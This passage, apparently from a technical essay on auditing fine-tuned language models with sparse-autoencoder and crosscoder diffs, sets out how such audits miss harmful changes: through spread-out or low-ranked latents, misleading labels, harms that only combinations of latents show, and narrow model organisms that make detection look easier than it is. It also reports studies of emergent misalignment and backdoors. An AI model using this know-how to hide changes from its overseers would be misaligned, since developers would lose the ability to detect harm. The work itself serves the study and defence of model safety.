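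Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor of this kind. For each of seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, they found a direction by contrasting the earlier model's activations under opposing instructions. They then trained a classifier on how far different fine-tuning runs had moved the model along these directions, and tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs on other datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

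| What the monitor measured | Share of dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% |
| Length of the average shift | 24.0% |
| Changes in sparse autoencoder latents | 31.8–41.9% |
| Movement along seven random directions | 43.9% |

The row for sparse autoencoders shows that a dictionary can be a poor basis for detecting a harm that is easy to detect using other directions. The result is for a classifier that received latents as input, so it doesn't show how often a person reading those latents would miss a change.

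The trait monitor also has limits. Like a behavioural test, it covers only harms that someone has specified in advance. It missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints when the team removed nearly all the clearly dangerous runs from its training data. A version trained on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until the team recalibrated it. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, and the team did not test it on hidden backdoors.

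### How the choice of dictionary can spread a change

The dictionary partly determines whether a change looks concentrated in a few latents or spread over many. Suppose two latents have orthogonal directions and fine-tuning shifts the activation by 1 along one of them. If the dictionary instead had both directions rotated by 45 degrees, the same shift would move both latents by about 0.71. With 400 latents, a suitable rotation turns a shift of 1 in one latent into a shift of 0.05 in each.

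Reconstruction quality cannot reveal the problem. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, prove this for a simplified dictionary that reconstructs activations by projecting them onto a set of orthogonal directions $W$. Multiplying by a rotation $Q$ gives a new dictionary $W' = WQ$, and

$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

so both dictionaries reconstruct every activation identically. Their latents, however, can divide the information very differently. A real sparse autoencoder has less freedom, because training favours directions that keep most latents inactive. But it chooses those directions to suit its training text, and they need not line up with what fine-tuning changed.

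Gupte and colleagues looked for this effect in models that they repeatedly trained on their own output. After each round, they updated the dictionary, which largely restored its reconstruction quality. In Pythia-160M, simple classifiers that used all the latents worked about as well as they did for a control model trained on real text, but classifiers limited to the one, two or five most useful latents did worse. The information was therefore still there but less concentrated. Results for Gemma 2 2B were mixed, so updating a dictionary does not always have this effect.

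The problem could be worse for a fixed dictionary that the developer trained only on the earlier model. Suppose fine-tuning adds a shift of length 1 in a random direction to Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations. The shift's component along a typical latent's direction would be about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. Even with 16,000 randomly oriented latents, there is about a 97% chance that the shift's component would not exceed 0.1 along any of them. Many of the latents would stay inactive, and much of the shift would end up in the reconstruction error. This case is pessimistic because fine-tuning does not move activations in random directions, but it shows how a large shift in a new direction can have almost no effect on the latents of an old dictionary.

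There is no single correct dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) found that latents in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one, and that large dictionaries also contained information that smaller ones lacked. Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different latents (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025).

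Kassem and colleagues enlarged their dictionary to about 114,000 latents, more than five times its usual size. The number of latents that controlled the planted behaviour rose from one or two to about six. All of them worked in steering tests, so the change was still easy to find. But an inspector who read only the top three would have missed half of them, and a count of changed latents would have made the change look broader.

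A developer can guard against this by repeating the diff with several dictionaries of different sizes and from different training runs. They should also examine the activation differences directly, for example by finding the few directions that account for most of the variation. If one direction dominates but no latent stands out, the dictionary has probably split the change across several latents.

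### Are real changes concentrated?

The evidence is mixed, partly because studies measure different things. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and applied the same sparse autoencoder to the model before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Zeroing the most-changed latents reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics quickly, while zeroing random latents reduced it much less.

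Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly affects a small subset of latents. That is a fair reading for someone trying to identify the purpose of the training, but the other 75% matters more to someone relying on a negative result. An inspector who read all 100 latents would have found the mathematics but could have missed a harmful side effect among the thousands of latents that changed less.

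In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found signs of a more widespread change. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after, using dictionaries trained on the model before fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the two models' activations never fell below 0.96, but the similarity between their latents fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after training on logical inference. Some of the affected latents had no obvious connection to the task.

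The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. A large component that fine-tuning doesn't change can also keep the similarity high. For example, if that component made up 91% of the squared length, the overall similarity would be 0.96 even if the rest had a similarity of only 0.557. Part of the drop in the latents may also come from using an old dictionary on the fine-tuned model. Chopra's results show that many latents can respond to fine-tuning, but not that the model has changed in many independent ways.

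Changes in the raw activations can be concentrated in a few directions. Nghiem and colleagues compared the average shifts from different fine-tuning runs for each of their four main models. In each model, five directions accounted for at least 96.9% of the variation between runs. Having only 12 runs per model limits how many directions could appear, but the concentration was well above that in their random comparisons. Averages can also hide changes that affect only a few inputs.

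These findings are compatible, because fine-tuning may push activations along a few directions that the dictionary then divides among hundreds of latents. The organisms that Kassem and colleagues used are probably easier cases than most real updates, because each had narrow training with one main purpose. A production update that combines many kinds of training could change more latents for harmless reasons, which would make a small harmful change harder to find.

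Latents can also shift when the model has not changed. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) added irrelevant context or formatting to prompts and found that some latents repeatedly moved in the same direction. The latents they selected on some versions of a prompt moved as expected on other versions 95% of the time. Developers should therefore give both models in a diff identical text, including any chat template. They can also measure how much the earlier model's latents move when they reformat the prompts. If fine-tuning moved a latent by less than that, the shift alone is little reason for concern, although many such shifts could add up.

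### Subliminal learning as a test case

Subliminal learning can look like an example of a change spread over many latents. Researchers usually give a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of cats, and have it write lists of numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the original model, on those numbers. The student often acquires the preference even though the numbers have no visible connection to cats, so someone inspecting the training data would have no reason to test for it.

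Delta-Crosscoder found a related latent in the cat-loving Qwen model, and the texts that activated it most contained both number patterns and words about cats. Steering with this latent had weak effects, and on unrelated prompts it neither reliably strengthened the preference nor removed it. Steering the model from before fine-tuning made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. However, subtracting the latent did stop the fine-tuned model from naming cats when asked for its favourite animal. Kassem and colleagues describe the preference as "diffuse and context-dependent".

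Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that this depends on how the teacher got its preference. They gave some teachers a system prompt and steered others by adding a vector at one layer. Students of steered teachers changed mostly along that vector, and the change peaked sharply at the layer where the researchers had added it. The words most closely associated with the change were "cats" and its variants, so an inspector would easily notice it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern, and the peak moved when the researchers steered different layers of the teacher.

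Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak at any layer, although their preferences were comparable or stronger. To test whether one direction could explain the preference, Hadley and Gultepe froze the model and trained only a single steering vector on the same numbers. This reproduced the preference with numbers from steered teachers but not with numbers from prompted ones. The preference from prompted teachers may therefore need several directions or layers, or it may depend on where in the text the change occurs, which the test did not vary because they added the vector at every token.

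In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students they had trained with LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small add-on to each weight matrix instead of the full matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B, most of the effect came from the add-ons acting on the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, particularly in early layers. Switching the add-ons off only at that word largely removed the preference. With smaller add-ons, keeping only the largest component of each weight update preserved most of the effect. So a preference that looks diffuse in an average over many tokens can be concentrated in a few places.

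The effect was also fragile. In one version, a student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50% of answers with the default system prompt but only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. They also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe found a strong effect in Llama 3.1 8B, so it remains unclear when the effect occurs.

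Subliminal learning is therefore good evidence that a diff can make a concentrated change look diffuse, though it only weakly supports the claim that harmful changes are usually spread out. A developer who fine-tunes on another model's outputs should run the diff with the system prompt that the released model will use, and measure the change on the prompt's tokens separately. A comparison on plain text could show almost no change even if users would see the preference in half of the released model's answers.

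## Count the changed latents that nobody has explained

A diff can turn up thousands of changed latents, and researchers usually read only a small fraction of them. They rank the latents by how much fine-tuning changed them, keep those at the top, label each one from the texts that activate it most, and test some by steering. Each step leaves some latents unexplained, because they rank too low for anyone to read, have no clear label, or have a label that fits their strongest examples but not the other texts that activate them. A developer who reports a negative result should count all of these latents, because nobody has shown that they are harmless.

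### OpenAI's search for the cause of emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to find out why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice or insecure code. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen and kept the top 1,000, about 0.05% of the total.

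The team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents and had another model grade the answers. These are the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly:

| Rank by increase in activity | Label |
|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice |
| 249 | Understatement |
| 269 | Scathing review |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction |
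| 340 | "What not to do" |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration |
| 573 | First-person narrative |

None of the nine latents that rose more than the toxic persona latent are on this list of ten. An inspection of only the ten largest increases, like the one in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, would have included one latent from the list, and an inspection of the top 100 would have included four.

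The order of the steps also mattered. Wang and colleagues steered with all 1,000 latents before they interpreted any, so a dull label could not exclude a latent from the test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a version with less steering on four other models. The researchers took the 200 latents with the largest rises and falls, sorted them by label, and used those groups to choose about 30 per model for steering. They found plausible groups, such as latents for manipulation and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). But a team that chooses by label would probably never test a latent called "first-person narrative".

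Some of OpenAI's results favour diffing. When the team ranked latents using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and the three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. A diff can also detect a problem before a behavioural test does. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona latent became more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment evaluation.

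However, the team already knew what they were looking for when they selected that latent. They call the audit relatively straightforward because the behaviour was known, common and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They don't know how well anyone could pick out the harmful latents in a ranking without an evaluation that elicits the harm.

### Latents that became less active

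The first search covered only latents whose activity had risen. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described a search of the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. Steering the misaligned models with some of these latents made them behave well again. The latent whose activity had fallen most had the strongest effect. Reactivating it reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model, without making the answers incoherent.

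Inspectors who looked only for something new in the fine-tuned model would have missed this, because the model had partly lost a safeguard. They could also have missed it if they had only suppressed latents in the original model, because many of the latents that best restored good behaviour had little effect when OpenAI did this. A developer should therefore steer in both directions and on both models.

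The ten strongest of these latents ranked between 1st and 950th by how far they had fallen. Because one ranked so close to the cut-off, a longer search might well have found more. The two searches together tested only 2,000 latents, about 0.1% of the dictionary.

### Ranking by attribution

The latents that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause a behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning raises latent A by 5 units and latent B by 0.5, but each unit of B affects the harmful answer 100 times as much as a unit of A. B then contributes ten times as much to the harm as A, even though A ranks higher in the diff.

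Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to rank latents by their effect instead. They took prompts that a misaligned model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and collected one answer of each kind per prompt. For each answer, they estimated how much latent $i$ contributed at token $t$ of the prompt:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

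Here $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. The first factor, with its minus sign, measures how much a small push along the latent's direction would raise the answer's probability. The second measures how much further the activation lies in that direction than average. A latent scores highly only if both are large. The researchers averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one.

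Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the top 100 by change in activity, for two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. The other sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, more latents from the attribution list could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The comparison covers the lists' effects but not their overlap, so it doesn't give the share of causal latents that the activity ranking missed. They expect the activity ranking to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many things at once.

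Attribution is hard to use as evidence that fine-tuning caused no harmful change, because it needs examples of the bad behaviour. The researchers used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second. If a model misbehaves in 1 answer in 1,000, a developer would need to sample about 35,000 answers to collect 35 bad ones. If the model has never misbehaved in testing, the developer has no bad answers to run attribution on. The formula is also only a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate when a latent's effect levels off.

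Attribution is still useful for a named harm that occurs rarely, but developers have to rank latents by how much they changed to look for harms that nobody has seen.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

The same latent ranked first by attribution for both models. It also steered the models towards the bad behaviour more strongly than any other latent on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that activated it most as long political arguments about policy, governance and ideological conflict. But steering with it made the model's answers provocative and aggressive, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. An inspector who had only GPT-5's description of the texts might have overlooked the most important latent.

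Similarly, OpenAI's label for the latent whose activation had fallen most depended on which texts the researchers looked at. It appeared to represent explanatory content on web text, but on chat text it was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Further tests linked it to the model's helpful-assistant persona.

Automated labelling usually starts from very few texts. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude Opus 4.1 label each latent from the ten texts that activated it most. They then checked each label by asking Claude to pick out those ten texts after they were mixed with ten random ones. The average accuracy was 88%. This test is easy because a label can pass it and still be wrong about every weaker activation.

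A stricter test asks a model to predict from the label where the latent will be active across a range of texts, and measures the correlation with its actual activity. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, did this for latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They counted a label as adequate if the correlation exceeded 0.2:

| Model that wrote the labels | Average correlation | Share of labels above 0.2 |
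|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 43% |

Newer models may write better labels, but even the best average correlation here, 0.33, accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a latent's activity.

Developers can reduce these errors by reading texts from the whole range of a latent's activity. Suppose 80% of the texts that activate a latent are fiction and 20% are real plans for violence, but fiction activates it more strongly. The ten texts that activate it most strongly could all be fiction. A random sample of 20 activating texts would have about a 99% chance of including at least one real plan.

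### Latents reserved for one model

Cut-offs are less of a problem if the dictionary itself separates new latents from shared ones. With an ordinary crosscoder, researchers have to guess after training which latents are exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) has 131,072 latents, which they divided into three blocks before training. One block of 6,554 can reconstruct only the first model's activations, another of the same size can reconstruct only the second model's, and the remaining 117,964 are shared. A latent in the first block therefore has a direction of length exactly zero in the second model.

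The researchers tested the DFC on pairs of models with different architectures. In Qwen3-8B, they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, the model became more truthful about the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to discuss. They also found a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier work had led them to expect the political latents, but they had not known about the copyright one. An ordinary crosscoder for the Qwen and Llama pair found only one, less exclusive version of the Communist Party latent.

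The researchers recommend the DFC for finding candidates for closer study. They say most of its exclusive latents do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post about the same work, calls the method "not a silver bullet" but describes it as a high-recall screening tool, meaning one that misses few real differences.

The evidence that the DFC has high recall comes mainly from a toy model with 2,048 artificial concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one side. In that test, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than other crosscoders did, usually with more false positives. No one has a complete list of the differences between two real models, so no one can measure what share of them the DFC finds. The paper describes the method as not "an infallible method for discovering all model-exclusive behaviors".

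In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that a DFC can struggle to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. They also choose the size of each block in advance, so the number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how much the models differ.

### How many harmful latents could remain unread

Inspectors who cannot read every changed latent can read a random sample and calculate how many harmful ones they might have missed. Suppose $K$ of $N$ changed latents are harmful, and inspectors read $n$ at random. The probability that their sample contains no harmful latent is

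$$\binom{N-K}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n} \approx \Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)^K$$

In the L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents seemed exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. If inspectors read 300 of them and found nothing harmful, up to about 30 of the 3,176, or 1%, could still be harmful at 95% confidence. With 30 harmful latents, inspectors would find none of them about 5% of the time.

| Latents read at random, out of 3,176 | Harmful latents that could remain, at 95% confidence |
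|---|---|
| 30 | 300 |
| 300 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 1,588 | 4 |
| 3,018 | 0 |

Inspectors would have to read 95% of the list to rule out even one harmful latent at this level of confidence. Thirty latents could still matter, because Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by steering with a single one.

The bound does not apply if the 300 latents read are the top of a ranking, because they are not a random sample. The rest of the list could contain any number of harmful latents, and OpenAI's results show that important ones can rank low. A sensible compromise is to read the top 100 and a random 200 of the other 3,076. If none of these is harmful, up to 44 of the 3,076 could still be harmful. This bound is slightly weaker but still covers the whole list.

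The bound of 30 also holds only if inspectors recognise every harmful latent they read. If they recognise half, the bound rises to about 60. A developer can estimate the fraction they recognise by mixing known harmful latents into the sample without telling the inspectors which they are.

Latents without a reliable label should be counted separately. With the best labelling model that Weng and colleagues tested, about a fifth of the labels failed. At that rate, about 60 of the 300 sampled latents and 635 of the full 3,176 would be unexplained. The inspectors could then say that none of the 240 latents they understood was harmful, but they could not say this about all 300. The report on the diff should therefore state how many latents changed, how many the inspectors read and how they chose them, how many had a label that passed a test on varied texts, and how many the inspectors steered.

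### Harm that no single latent shows

All these bounds count harmful latents, so they rely on an inspector being able to see the harm by examining one latent at a time. But a harmful behaviour may depend on several latents that each look harmless. For example, a latent for writing code and a latent for concealing information both have ordinary uses, but a model that activates them together may be hiding a flaw in a program.

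A sample of latents covers a much smaller share of combinations than of single latents. The 3,176 latents form about 5 million pairs. A sample of 300 contains 44,850 of those pairs, or 0.9%, and less than 0.1% of the possible groups of three. Inspectors who read all 3,176 latents separately would still not have examined any pairs.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that a single latent can be a poor match for a harmful trait. They obtained directions for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in Llama without using a dictionary, then compared each direction with every latent in the crosscoder. The highest cosine similarities were 0.35 for evil, 0.38 for sycophancy and 0.26 for hallucination. Even the closest of these matches, for sycophancy, accounts for only about 14% of the direction's squared length.

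Wang and colleagues also found that no single latent's effect matched any misaligned model's pattern of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with the latent for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Several latents were harmful by themselves, so examining them individually still worked. But this method would miss a harm that appears only when individually harmless latents are active together. Steering with groups of latents whose activations often rise together would test some of these combinations, but there are far too many to test them all.

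### A second dictionary contains different latents

Even if inspectors read and understood every changed latent, they would have examined only one of many possible dictionaries, because dictionary training starts from random numbers.

Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of dictionaries that differed only in this starting point. They counted two latents as shared if their directions and their rules for switching on both had cosine similarities of at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary, only 30% were shared, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

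Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. A meaningful latent can therefore be missing from another run. The latents that activated least often tended to be the ones missing from every other run, which is a concern for anyone looking for rare behaviour. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents, while longer training and an L1 penalty each increased that proportion.

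The DFC results varied similarly across five runs, some with smaller exclusive blocks. The broad Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four. Latents for narrower Chinese political narratives, such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. If each run independently has a 50% chance of finding a particular latent, three runs will all miss it 12.5% of the time, and five runs will all miss it about 3% of the time.

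Despite these results, a second dictionary may capture much the same information as the first but divide it differently among its latents. Gerasimov and others, cited by Delisle and Tan, found that groups of latents from different runs largely span the same space even when the individual latents do not match. They also found that the stable latents carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The different division still matters to inspectors who read latents one at a time.

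Developers who repeat the diff with several dictionaries should check whether the highest-ranked latents recur. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 latents that seemed most important to the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Delisle and Tan traced this to the dominant direction in the activations, which each run rebuilds from different latents. In the two Gemma 2 models, where that direction is weaker, about 90% of the top 50 recurred.

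## Estimate the miss rate with planted changes

A diff can miss a harmful change for any of the reasons above, and nobody knows how often each one applies. A developer therefore has to measure the overall miss rate by planting known harmful changes in copies of the earlier model.

### Setting up the test

The test has five steps:

1. Train model organisms from the same earlier model as the real update, each with a harmful change of the kind that the claim rules out. Use behavioural tests to confirm that each change is present and larger than $\delta$.
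2. Add control models with no harmful change. Some should be unchanged copies of the earlier model. Others should have had harmless fine-tuning that resembles the real update in size and variety.
3. Freeze the procedure. Write down the texts, layers, dictionary settings and number of latents to read, and what inspectors must report for a detection to count.
4. Give the models to inspectors who don't know which ones are harmful, how many are, or what the planted changes do.
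5. Count the organisms that the inspectors clear, which gives an estimate of the miss rate, and the controls that they flag, which gives an estimate of the false alarm rate.

Without controls, a team could achieve a miss rate of zero by flagging every model. Controls also expose false detections. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a method that searches the weight changes for a backdoor's trigger, and for some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second in the whole vocabulary. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless controls, whose training data also contained the trigger. The method had found a word that the model learned to read during fine-tuning, which is not evidence of a backdoor.

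The definition of a detection matters as much as the controls. Suppose a developer trains a model organism to give dangerous medical advice, and the inspectors report only that the update "concerns medicine". That report should count as a miss, because a developer whose real update used medical data would expect the same finding and release the model.

The miss rate also depends on the strength of the planted change. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) average a model organism's weights with those of the model it came from, so that it behaves more like an ordinary model. A developer could gradually weaken a planted change the same way to find the strength below which inspectors no longer detect it. If that strength is well above $\delta$, the test doesn't support the claim.

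### Two validation steps in Anthropic's sketch

The first of the safety case sketches that Anthropic published in 2024 describes two ways to run this kind of test. In step V1.1, the imagined developer tests three model organisms that they consider "representative of the most plausible forms of malign AI". They can train a dictionary on the pretrained model and check that its latents still work in the organisms, which takes less effort but only works if the latents keep their meaning through fine-tuning. Or they can run the whole pipeline on each organism, including the search for worrying latents, without using any information about how the organism was made. A developer who uses crosscoders needs to test the whole pipeline, because every pair of models requires a new crosscoder.

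The pipeline passes V1.1 if some latents of concern activate every time a model organism misbehaves, stay inactive in benign situations, and prevent the harm when switched off. The last condition rules out latents that accompany the harm without causing it.

In step V1.4, a red team builds misaligned organisms that are meant to escape detection, and a blue team runs the full procedure on them. The red team knows the procedure but not which latents the blue team is watching. It can build an organism however it likes, as long as it can explain how the behaviour could plausibly arise in real training, for example through poisoned data. In the sketch's hypothetical results, the blue team catches every organism.

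Anthropic lists several weaknesses in these tests. Real misalignment may arise through different mechanisms from those in the model organisms. Good organisms are hard to make, so they may not vary much. Over repeated games, the blue team could end up tuning its procedure to those organisms, even if it never learns how the red team built them. The plausibility rule is open to interpretation and could favour either team. It is also unclear what counts as passing, for example if the red team wins one round and the blue team then improves its procedure and wins the rest.

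If the blue team changes its procedure after a miss, the new procedure has no test results, so the count should restart with organisms the team has not seen. The developer should also report the failed rounds. Suppose a procedure misses 5% of harmful changes, and passing a round means catching 59 organisms in a row. The procedure has about a 5% chance of passing any one round. If the developer responds to each failure with a change that doesn't lower the miss rate, then tries again with 59 new organisms, the chance of passing within ten rounds is about 39%.

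### How many organisms it takes

If the true miss rate is $m$ and the trials are independent, the probability of detecting all $n$ planted changes is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of $m$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$m_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A higher miss rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The limit is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large. A single miss raises it considerably:

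| Organisms tested | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Even if all three organisms in V1.1 passed, the miss rate could be as high as 63%. At that rate, by the odds formula, a negative result would lower a 5% probability of harm only to 3.2%.

Kassem and colleagues reported a perfect score for Delta-Crosscoder on ten organisms, which puts an upper limit of 26% on its miss rate. The BatchTopK baselines detected four in ten, so their miss rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88% at 95% confidence.

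The same formula applies to false alarms. If inspectors flag none of 20 harmless controls, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. A moderate number of controls is usually enough, because even a 14% rate weakens a negative result only slightly.

These limits apply only to the mixture of changes that the developer planted. Suppose a developer tests ten organisms for each of six kinds of harm and misses none of the 60. The overall limit is about 5%, but the limit for any one kind of harm is 26%. If the real risk comes mostly from one of the six, the developer should use the 26% limit.

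### Why organisms from one recipe are not independent trials

The formula also assumes that each organism is an independent trial, but organisms made in the same way tend to be similarly easy or hard to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods and two small base models to make 61 organisms with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that organisms showed it about equally often. They then compared how well several interpretability methods revealed the quirks.

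Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference for the cake-baking organisms, the only ones on which the team tried it. Changing the training method, the base model or the way the team generated the training data often made a large difference. The ranking of training methods from easiest to hardest varied with the quirk and the interpretability method. A developer who trains ten organisms with the same recipe and different random seeds may therefore learn little more than from training one.

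Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a developer trains $k$ organisms with each recipe, and the correlation between the results of two organisms from the same recipe is $\rho$, then $n$ organisms are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5 and a developer trains 60 organisms, ten from each of six recipes. They are worth about 11 independent organisms, and the upper limit with no misses is about 24% instead of 5%. If the 60 came from 30 recipes instead, with two organisms each, they would be worth about 40 and the limit would be about 7%. The value of $\rho$ is illustrative, but a developer with limited compute should clearly spend it on more recipes, not on more organisms per recipe.

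### Narrow training leaves readable traces

The main reason to distrust a low miss rate from this kind of test is that researchers usually make organisms by *narrow* fine-tuning, in which nearly all the training data concerns one behaviour. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this makes the behaviour unusually easy to find. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs neither a dictionary nor the fine-tuning data:

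1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and record the activations at the middle layer.
2. Average the difference between the two models at each of the five positions. This gives five vectors, $v_j = \mathbb{E}\,[a^F_j - a^E_j]$.
3. Translate each vector into words. One tool, the *logit lens*, applies the model's output layer to the vector as if it came from the last layer. Another, *Patchscope*, inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which words it predicts.
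4. Steer the fine-tuned model with each vector while it answers ordinary questions.

Between 20% and 80% of the top words from Patchscope were relevant to the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. Steering revealed the fine-tuning just as well. When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

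They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 organisms had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second model graded its answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades from five runs for each organism. For comparison, other agents could only see the models' ordinary answers and ask questions.

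| What the agent had | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

These are impressive results for such a simple method, but 91% isn't the detection rate a safety case needs. The agent could often earn a grade of 2 by naming only the general topic, such as cake baking for the models with false beliefs. It failed to reach a grade of 4 on 70% of the organisms. Every model had a planted objective, so the test didn't measure false alarms. Also, 20 of the 33 organisms came from one training method.

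Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $v_j$ with the same component from the earlier model. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text for two of the three models, as expected if the traces are overfitting. The result for the third model, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because replacing its activations along other directions also disrupted it.

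Ordinary updates don't seem to leave traces like these. When the researchers applied the method to broad chat training, they found little or nothing. They also compared some narrow organisms with the base model from before chat training, so the difference included both stages. The agent did about as well as before, which means the narrow training was still detectable among all the changes from chat training. A procedure could therefore find nearly every narrow organism and still miss the same behaviour in a production update that trains for many things at once.

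### Making the organisms more realistic

One remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Minder, Slocum and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added up to 80,000 unrelated ones. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about false facts substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded 2. The models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also generally learned the false facts less well, and this may partly explain why the traces weakened.

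A better diffing method can recover some of what mixing hides. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduced the word ranking, based on next-token predictions, that later revealed the whale backdoor. The ranking outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio tested, including two parts ordinary data to one part fine-tuning data. A miss rate measured with one diffing method therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

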